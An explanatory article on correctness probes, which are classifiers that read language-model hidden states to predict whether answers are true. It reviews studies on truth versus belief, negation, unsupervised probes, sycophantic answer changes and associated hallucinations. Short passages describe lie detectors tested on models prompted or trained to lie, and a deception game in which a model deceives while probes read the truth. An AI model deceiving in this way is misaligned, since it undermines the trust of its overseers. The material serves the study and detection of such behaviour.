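# Correctness probes that track model belief rather than truth

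## How a correctness probe works and how it picks an answer

A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a large language model and predicts whether an answer from that model is right. Language models state false things as fluently as true ones, and checking their answers with a search engine, a human expert, or a test suite for code takes time or money. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Its score can be used to flag answers that may be wrong, or to choose which answer to return when the model has produced several for one question.

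A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector of activations at one token position after one layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which has roughly 14 billion parameters, has 40 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. Training a probe requires access to these numbers, which text-only interfaces don't provide, so most of the research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

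### From samples to a chosen answer

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built a typical probe for Qwen3-14B. They had the model answer about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random, so separate runs on the same question, called samples, may end in different answers. A larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, compared every answer with the reference and labelled it right (1) or wrong (0). The researchers checked 700 samples by hand to see whether the grader was reliable. About 73 percent of the training answers were right.

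For each answer they recorded one hidden state h, at a fixed layer and a fixed token position, and fitted a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. It does this by minimising the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label, plus a penalty on large weights. With 5,120 weights and fewer than 10,000 examples, the probe could easily fit chance patterns in the training set, and the penalty reduces that risk. The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given state lies.

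The probe then scores a new answer with one weighted sum. One question was which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The reference answer is Glasgow, but in one sample Qwen3-14B answered York, and the probe scored that sample 0.665.

To pick an answer, the procedure samples several from the model, scores each with the probe, and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose four samples for the capital of Connecticut are Hartford, New Haven, Hartford and Bridgeport, with scores of 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 and 0.30. The procedure returns the first Hartford. Only the order of scores within a question matters, so the choice would be the same if every score were 0.2 lower. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure with 1,000 samples per question on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

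### Labels, tokens and layers

Two probes with the same formula can read quite different things, depending on choices that papers often put in an appendix.

A probe learns whatever separates answers labeled 1 from those labeled 0, so what it detects depends on how the labels were assigned. For trivia, the label usually records whether the answer matches a reference answer, as judged by string matching or another model. For code, it can come from running tests. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes on the same hidden states with two labels: whether a program passes its tests, and whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on the program is right. When the model correctly rejects a broken program, the first label is 0 and the second is 1.

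The mix of training examples also matters. Gekhman and colleagues trained mostly on questions that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled for the same question. Because each question then has one right and one wrong answer, its difficulty cannot help separate the labels, as it could if each question had only one answer.

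The token at which a probe reads the hidden state determines what information that state can contain. These models process text from left to right, so the state at the last token of the question depends only on the question and is the same for every sampled answer. A probe at that position can predict whether the model will do well on the question, but it gives every sample the same score. A probe after the answer reads a state that also depends on the answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so a probe can also be placed between the question and the answer. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions and chose the last token before the answer, where the state already reflects the reasoning and so differs between samples.

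Researchers usually fit one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on validation data, which is separate from the training and test questions. The best probes tend to come from layers in the middle of the model or somewhat later. In Qwen3-14B, probes from about layer 21 to layer 27 did best, and about equally well, while those from layers near the output did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

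### What the output already tells

A probe is worth having only if it improves on signals that come for free. The most direct is the output probability, the probability the model assigns to the tokens of an answer. For an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ and a question q, it is the product

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is about 0.65. Each further token can only lower the product, so researchers often take the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens, to make answers of different lengths comparable. In this example, the root is about 0.87.

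Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 0.06 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Averaging the entropy over an answer's tokens gives a score for the whole answer, where low entropy indicates high certainty.

Majority voting is another way to pick an answer. It samples the model several times on one question and returns the answer with the highest answer frequency, which is the share of samples that give that answer. In the Connecticut example, Hartford has a frequency of one half, so majority voting picks it, as the probe does. Majority voting needs no labels or hidden states, so it is the natural alternative to a probe when several samples are available.

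### Two early studies

This line of work goes back largely to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the 1 with 34 from another row. They fed the sentences to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and trained a classifier on the hidden state at the final token. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not yet a linear probe. To keep it from learning the subject matter, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for Llama 2-7b, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54 percent.

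Azaria and Mitchell also showed why a sentence's raw probability is a poor guide to whether it is true. OPT-6.7b gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than that of a longer, true sentence about water. The classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

Azaria and Mitchell described their classifier as separating what the model "believes" to be true from what it "believes" to be false, though the labels recorded only whether each statement was true. Some of their results can be interpreted in other ways. For Llama 2-7b, accuracy at the same layer was 92 percent on cities and 69 percent on chemical elements, and they conjectured that the training text covered cities more. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, accuracy dropped to between 56 and 64 percent, depending on the layer. The classifier called about 70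 percent of these sentences true, while human judges accepted 49 percent. Azaria and Mitchell took this as a hint that the classifier might call any plausible sentence true. A higher threshold, tuned on part of the data, raised accuracy at the best layer to 71 percent. *LUMOS* (2026) still uses this design, applying it to each of the four options of a multiple-choice question and choosing the one with the highest score.

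In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models write freely, instead of prepared sentences, and looked for where in an answer the correctness signal is strongest. They fitted linear probes at many layers and tokens of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal was strong just after the question, faded as the text went on, and peaked at what they call the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe reached 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the exact answer. The best score from output probabilities, also taken at the exact answer, was 0.75. With Llama3-8b-instruct, the probe's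 lead on the same questions was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

Their second finding was less encouraging. They trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the resulting figures exceeded 0.5, but the team had counted a reversed ranking as a success too, and a measure of that kind cannot fall below 0.5. More telling is the comparison with output probabilities. Once Orgad and colleagues subtracted what the probabilities achieve alone, little was left, except between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one. (In the same study they used probes to choose among 30 samples.)

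The problem persists in newer and larger models. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on algorithmic puzzles to predict whether Qwen3-Coder-30B's verdicts on its own programs were right. It scored 0.70 on held-out puzzles but 0.48 on practical programming tasks, no better than chance. Predicting whether the program itself passes its tests worked better, with scores of 0.84 on the puzzles and 0.66 on the practical tasks, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on the practical tasks. They attribute this transfer largely to the probe detecting which problems the model tends to fail.

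### Ranking questions and ranking answers

One way to judge a probe is by its calibration, or how closely its predicted probabilities match observed rates of correctness. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it scores near 0.7 are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across bins of answers with similar scores, weighted by bin size. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues found an error of 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for the confidence the model states in words.

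A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing an answer. Showing this requires two versions of AUROC. Pooled AUROC compares correct and wrong answers across all questions. Within-question AUROC compares correct and wrong answers to the same question, then averages over the questions that have both. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The table below uses that example but changes the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, which keeps the ranking and makes the calibration perfect.

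| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hard question | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both pooled | 10 | 10 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 |

Pooling gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. In 81 of them, the correct answer belongs to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question, so the correct answer scores higher. In one pair, the correct answer belongs to the hard question and the wrong one to the easy question, so the correct answer scores lower. In the remaining 18 pairs, both answers belong to the same question, so they tie and each pair counts half. The total is 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100, or 0.9. But because all answers to the same question have the same score, choosing the highest-scoring one means choosing at random.

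Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the relation in a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, and the within-question term weights every pair equally. In the table, λ is 0.18. With 500 easy and 500 hard questions of the same kind, it would be under 0.0004, so the pooled figure would depend almost entirely on comparisons between answers to different questions. Many probe studies use only one answer per question, which makes λ zero. In that case, a high pooled AUROC does not measure whether the probe could pick the right answer from several.

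### What the score responds to

The score in the table depends only on which question was asked, and it predicts correctness very well on average. A real probe may unintentionally do something similar, because training rewards any feature of the hidden state that correlates with the labels. That feature could be the truth of the answer, or it could be model belief, meaning what the model treats as true, as shown by the answer it favours and keeps across contexts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures belief in roughly this way, by consistency across related questions, but notes that whether language models have beliefs at all is still debated. Truth and belief differ only where the model is wrong. The probe could also rely on features that merely accompany correctness, such as a familiar subject, an easy question, or a frequent or short answer.

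Two papers give reason to take the rival explanations seriously. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes predicted a model's correctness about as well from another model's hidden states as from the model's own, for two of three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe choosing among four sampled answers was right on 27 of 32 questions, while a selector using only surface features of the text was right on 24. With so few questions, that gap is too small to be conclusive. It is similarly unclear whether the score of 0.665 for York reflects a mistaken but settled association between York and the title, or only that Qwen3-14B usually does well on trivia of this sort.

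## Whether a probe trained on true and false labels reads truth, belief or likelihood

A probe can give York a lower score than right answers only if its hidden state differs from theirs. The probe computes its score from the hidden state alone, so two answers with identical states get identical scores, even if only one is true. Real hidden states are never quite identical, so in practice right and wrong answers must differ in some regular way and, for a linear probe, along some direction. If they don't differ at all, neither more training data nor a more powerful classifier will help.

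### A calibrated probe that misses every confident error

Take 1,000 answers from an imaginary model, and suppose the hidden state reveals only whether the model was confident or unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 600 | 100 | 600/700 = 0.857 |
| Unsure answers | 90 | 210 | 90/300 = 0.30 |

Fitting pushes each score towards the share of right answers in its group, because that minimises the average loss, so the probe is calibrated. There are 690 × 310 = 213,900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 126,000 of them and lower in 9,000, and the other 78,900 tie. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (126,000 + 39,450) / 213,900, or about 0.77, which is within the range that Orgad and colleagues reported for probes on TriviaQA.

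Yet the probe cannot distinguish the model's 100 confident errors from its 600 confident right answers, because it scores them all 0.857. Those errors make up almost a third of the model's mistakes. The probe's calibration and overall AUROC don't show this problem, but its AUROC on the confident answers alone does, because it is 0.5, the level expected from chance.

A real hidden state holds thousands of numbers and records more than confidence. Suppose it also records whether a question is about a minor historical figure, and that such questions account for 80 of the 100 confident errors but only 60 of the 600 confident right answers. A fitted probe can then give confident answers about minor figures a score of 60/140, or 0.43, and other confident answers 540/560, or 0.96, which raises its AUROC to 0.87. The probe no longer follows the model's belief, since it scores 80 confident wrong answers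 below one half. But it doesn't read truth either, since it gives the 60 confident right answers about minor figures the same low score.

A probe trained on true labels can predict whether a statement is true without reading what the language model believes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts stock prices well by predicting the opposite of what a reliably wrong uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he thinks. A probe can correct for a model's errors in this way only if the errors follow a pattern that shows in the hidden state and the probe's training data contains enough of them with the right label. Associated hallucinations, which are false answers that rest on a real association in the model's training text, may leave no such pattern.

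### Truth and probable text

True sentences tend to be more probable than false ones, so a probe trained on true and false sentences might only detect probable text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters by looking for sentences where the true ones are not more probable than the false ones.

Negation helps separate truth from likelihood. For sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the log probability from the 70-billion-parameter model correlate at 0.85. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model still assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation is 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

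Marks and Tegmark also built a training set with no factual content, made up of 10,000 texts whose last token was either the most probable or the 100th most probable continuation according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained to tell these apart, which detects probable text by design, did well on the plain Spanish statements, where probability and truth agree, but worse than chance on several datasets where they disagree. Probes trained on true and false sentences transferred better, especially in the larger models. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the plain Spanish statements in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. This is only limited evidence that they detect truth, because a detector of probable text also does well on those statements. The improvement in accuracy on negated Spanish sentences after negated city sentences were added to the training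 set is better evidence.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use what the probes read. They gave the model a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to judge. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the new statement to make a false statement look true, or subtracted it to make a true one look false. On their scale, 0 means the model's verdict did not change, and 1 means the model judged the altered statement as it judges unaltered statements with the opposite truth value.

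| Direction used in the 13-billion model | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|
| City sentences and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City sentences and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference of means is the average hidden state of the true sentences minus that of the false ones. It moved the verdicts far more than the logistic regression direction did, although the two classify the Spanish statements about equally well. So an accurate probe may rest on a direction that has little influence on the model's output. The last row complicates the case that the model represents truth separately from probability, since a direction not based on facts also moved the verdicts a lot. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because the test used the plain Spanish statements, where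 truth and probability almost coincide.

Marks and Tegmark's results count strongly against probability as the whole explanation, but they do much less to show whether the probe tracks truth or belief. They chose simple, uncontroversial statements that the models would very likely get right, so what is true, what the models treat as true and what most people think almost always coincide. They acknowledge that they can't tell truth from "commonly believed".

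*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation of why a system trained only to predict text would represent truth at all. It describes a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true from false statements along a line, because identifying one statement as false helped it predict that the next would be false too. Experiments with pretrained language models supported the pattern. If truth encodings arise this way, they depend partly on which statements tend to appear together, so a falsehood that usually appears among truths could be encoded as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies truth probes to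 falsehoods that people once believed, also warns that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

### Negation and other properties that fit the labels

Levinstein and Herrmann had shown the same year that a truth probe can fail badly. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would score around 50 percent. The ranges in the table cover three late layers.

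| Test sentences | Training data | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Other topics | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | All topics, plus negations from the other column's topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The probes' 37 percent accuracy is below the roughly 50 percent expected from a probe that had merely lost the signal. They often gave a negated sentence the label that was correct for the original, as if they were responding to the close association of "earth", "orbit" and "sun". Their accuracy was barely above chance even when the training data included the original versions of the test sentences, along with negated sentences on another topic.

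*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work from 2024 that explains part of this. That work found that a direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated sentences to the training data separates the two.

Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied data to produce better probes, but their deeper objection is that many properties other than truth can match the labels throughout a dataset. They list about a dozen, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". The problem is hard to avoid because researchers can safely label only statements on which these properties agree. A disputed claim about the minimum wage would help distinguish them, but nobody can give it an uncontroversial label.

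Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the sentence that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann do not consider unambiguously true. If enough popular half-truths are labeled true, a probe for common belief will match the labels better than a probe for truth.

### Whose opinion a probe recovers

If labels cause the difficulty, one response is to train without them. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes pairs of opposite statements, x⁺ and x⁻, and looks for a probe p whose scores behave like probabilities, by minimising

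[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from meeting that condition by scoring everything 0.5. The hope was that few things in a language model besides its knowledge would satisfy both terms.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking almost any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question begins with a vowel. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h gives two scores that add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe that tracks knowledge can't achieve a lower loss than this. Which property a probe finds depends on what stands out most in the hidden states.

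Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an unsupervised probing method, often detected something other than the model's knowledge. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on sentences and their negations, its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. At the last layer, its scores averaged 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive. When they ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", the accuracy of three unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to chance. Two of the methods accurately sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did CCS in many runs.

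A more realistic version replaced the random word with a person's view. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. In a further test, the prompt described only her general outlook, which was the same each time, and did not state her opinion on each text. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still learned her implied opinion on texts about companies.

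Training on labels protects a correctness probe from the crudest of these failures. In the Alice experiment, the sentiment of the reviews was still visible in the hidden states as a weaker grouping, and a probe trained on labels could learn to detect it. But hidden states also record what someone in the text thinks, and this can still mislead a labelled probe. If users in the training conversations usually suggest right answers, the probe can score well by tracking the user's opinion, and it will then go wrong when a user is mistaken.

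### Statements on which a model has no view

Training a probe on two labels also assumes that the model sorts every statement into true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) reject this assumption in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They argue that a model may give enough support to a statement, to its negation, or to neither. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if Bissau never appeared in the model's training data, that label gives no information about the model.

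To study the missing class, they wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters each.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let binary probes abstain by combining each one with conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set held both labels or none, the statement counted as "neither". The binary probes still often classified statements about invented cities confidently as true or false. A three-class classifier did better. Their preferred version of it, which also transferred best to new topics, reads every token of the sentence, because the truth value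 may be clearest at a word such as "Latvia" rather than at the full stop. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they would be if truth and falsehood lay on a single line.

The comparison somewhat favours the three-class probes over the binary ones because only their training data included invented names. The "neither" class may also partly detect made-up words, which need not resemble the names of real but little-known cities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented entities are stand-ins that need further validation.

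In this study's steering tests, the three-class method's "true" direction shifted the models' outputs towards the correct word by 0.44 standardised units, compared with 0.16 for a difference of means. But another binary method reached 0.41 with a direction that transferred poorly between topics, so a direction can influence the output without being a general representation of truth.

A correctness probe's scores are hardest to use in practice when they are near 0.5. Such a score may mean that the model has no view, or that it has a firm view the probe can't read. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which call for different responses, such as looking up the answer or finding a better probe.

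### What would count as belief

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs for a probe to read. Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", and Shanahan argued that such models only predict which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the goal with the means. An investor may care only about profit, yet she forms beliefs about companies because they help her make money. Tracking what is true could similarly help a model predict text, so Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

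They take three conditions from a 2023 paper by Harding on when an activation pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The forecaster's predictions fail the second condition because the uncle buys stocks based on his own opinion, not the forecaster's. If a correctness probe beats chance, the direction it found meets the first condition, but training the probe does not test whether the model uses that direction.

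The difference between belief and truth matters most when a model is confidently wrong. A probe for belief should give the wrong answer a high score, while a probe for truth should give it a low one. Training on accurate labels penalises high scores for wrong answers, so if a correctness probe still reads belief, it does so because the labels and hidden states contained no better signal.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later proposed four criteria: accuracy, coherence (for example, between a statement and its negation), uniformity across subjects, and use. They cite experiments that show the limits of relying on any one criterion alone.

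Applying such criteria requires cases where something other than the probe establishes what the model believes, and these are scarce. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined models trained to lie, which are used to test lie detectors, and found that there was often no evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they wrote. On cases with better evidence of belief, they tested four detectors: two probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a second language model that reads the chain of thought. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On models trained to lie, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The language model reading the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly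 because the procedure for verifying beliefs favoured beliefs visible in the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Following a frozen probe through a conversation

Another way to separate truth from belief is to change the situation while keeping the probe fixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* explains that when a model always answers truthfully, the correct answer and the model's output are the same in every training example, so the probe could be reading either. In its deception game, probes fitted in truthful contexts still read the true answer at middle layers when the model had to deceive, and reversed only at later layers. The study recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions, because a probe refitted in each condition may find a different direction each time.

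In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) applied a probe to conversations. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 trivia questions. Tran averaged the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each answer, fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the first answers were right, and then froze its weights. In some conversations, the user then asked for the answer again or agreed with it. In others, the user called the answer wrong and proposed a replacement, which was either the right answer or a plausible false one.

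If the probe read truth, its score should rise only when a wrong answer gives way to the right one.

| User's second message | What the answer did | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | Stayed wrong | +0.38 |
| Proposes a false answer | Stayed wrong | +0.27 |
| Proposes a false answer | Right, then wrong | −0.35 |
| Supplies the right answer | Stayed wrong | +0.27 |
| Supplies the right answer | Wrong, then right | +0.64 |

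The score rose on answers that stayed wrong, whatever the user did. Of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong and kept wrong when asked again, the score rose on 79. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks whether the model keeps an answer, not whether the answer is true, and calls the score a persistence readout. That name is slightly too simple, because the rise doesn't require the model to repeat the same words. In 14 cases the model changed the wording of its wrong answer and the score still rose, by 0.32 on average.

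These figures are weaker evidence because they come from the questions used to fit the probe. The probe separates right from wrong first answers perfectly on those questions, so the scores for wrong answers start near 0 and have almost no room to fall. The score rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset before Tran refitted the probe five times, each time leaving out the questions it would later score. After refitting, the score still rose on Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.32 both when the user asked again and when the user agreed, and on Llama-3-8B, by 0.20 and 0.12 respectively. The rise on Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero. The score fell on Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and on Qwen2.5-14B it fell in one condition and rose in the other.

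Tran also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and none of them matched the held-out rise on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B, so the rise is unlikely to be an accident of fitting. Second-turn answers might still score higher whatever their content, an effect that would be hidden in right answers already near 1. Scores fell by 0.35 when right answers turned wrong, which counts against a uniform increase, though those answers probably started near the top and could only fall. Rising output probability doesn't seem to explain the result either, since changes in output probability and probe score were only weakly related among the persistent errors.

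On held-out questions, the frozen probe's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.85 for first answers to 0.65 after the user had argued for a false one. The AUROC of output probability fell about as far. A signal that is easier to obtain, the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, kept an AUROC near 0.86. After such an exchange, asking the model this question would have been a better way to decide which answers to trust than using the frozen probe.

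It is unclear whether the persistent errors should be called beliefs, because they survive repeated questioning but change easily when the user suggests another answer. Of the 81 on Qwen2.5-7B, repeated requests through the tenth turn corrected three, and asking the question again in a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent of them, depending on the phrasing. Suggestion also changed right answers, and 77 of 119 turned wrong when the user stated a false answer without claiming that the model was wrong. The probe's score rose most, by 0.64, where the model had just adopted an answer from the user. The probe may be reading the answer the model is currently giving more than anything the model would keep across contexts.

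Tran makes no claim about what the model believes and did not test whether the direction influences its answers, so the condition of use is unmet. The study did not set out to find this pattern. It tested a hypothesis, fixed in advance, that the frozen probe would predict correctness after misleading persuasion better than the model's stated confidence, and the result was inconclusive. If the score measured how firmly a model holds an answer, the errors with the highest scores should be the hardest to correct. But on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the score did not predict which errors the models would keep after the user supplied the right answer.

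## Confident errors that look like knowledge inside the model

A language model can produce a false answer in the same way as a true one, by drawing on something it learned about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared these errors with plain guesses. Probes detected the guesses easily but had difficulty distinguishing the other errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues argue that "hallucination", the term researchers use for false output, covers two different processes.

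### How one association gives a true answer and a false one

Their account builds on 2023 work by Geva and colleagues, who traced how a model completes a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". In the early layers, the hidden states at the tokens of the name take on information about the person, such as his offices, his family and the places he has lived. In the middle layers, this information moves to the last token of the prompt through attention, the mechanism that lets the hidden state at one token draw on the states at earlier tokens. The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence, and "Honolulu" becomes the most probable continuation.

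None of these steps compares the result with the facts. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, so the hidden states at his name carry a strong link to that city. The link gives a right answer if the prompt asks where he taught law. It gives a wrong one if the model also completes the sentence about his birthplace with "Chicago". (In the paper's own example, the true completion is that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the example is itself an error of the kind it is meant to contrast with.)

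A model has little to recall about a person who hardly appears in its training text. It may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a plausible American city, without using anything specific to her. Cheang and colleagues predicted that hidden states would show whether the model had recalled something about the subject. If so, a probe should detect errors like "Portland" but miss those like "Chicago", where the model did recall something about the subject.

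### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

The experiment used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, based on facts from Wikidata, a public database. The base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each prompt with greedy decoding. A program compared the name or date in each answer with the database, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct graded the answers that the program could not match.

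They then ran each prompt again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, so that later tokens could no longer draw on the name. If the prediction hardly changes, the model was making little use of the name. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities before blocking (P) and after it (Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

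The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its maximum is about 0.69, when the two distributions share no tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If blocking changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.01. If blocking changes them to 0.1 and 0.9 instead, it is 0.37.

Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They called errors above it associated hallucinations and all other errors unassociated hallucinations.

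| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's errors. The threshold for counting an error as associated is strict, because the error must depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Many errors that rest partly on an association may fall below this threshold, so the unassociated group may not consist only of blind guesses.

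### What the probes could separate

LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states differ between the two kinds of error. At layer 25, Cheang and colleagues compared last-token hidden states across prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, but about 0.2 among right answers and among associated hallucinations. Their explanation is that when the model recalls little about a person, the last hidden state mostly reflects the prompt's wording, which is the same for everyone. When it recalls something specific, the state moves in a direction that depends on the person. Unassociated hallucinations therefore form a cluster that a probe can find, while associated ones are scattered among the right answers.

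The team trained each probe on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested it on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Right answers against associated hallucinations | Right answers against unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
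| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Output probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

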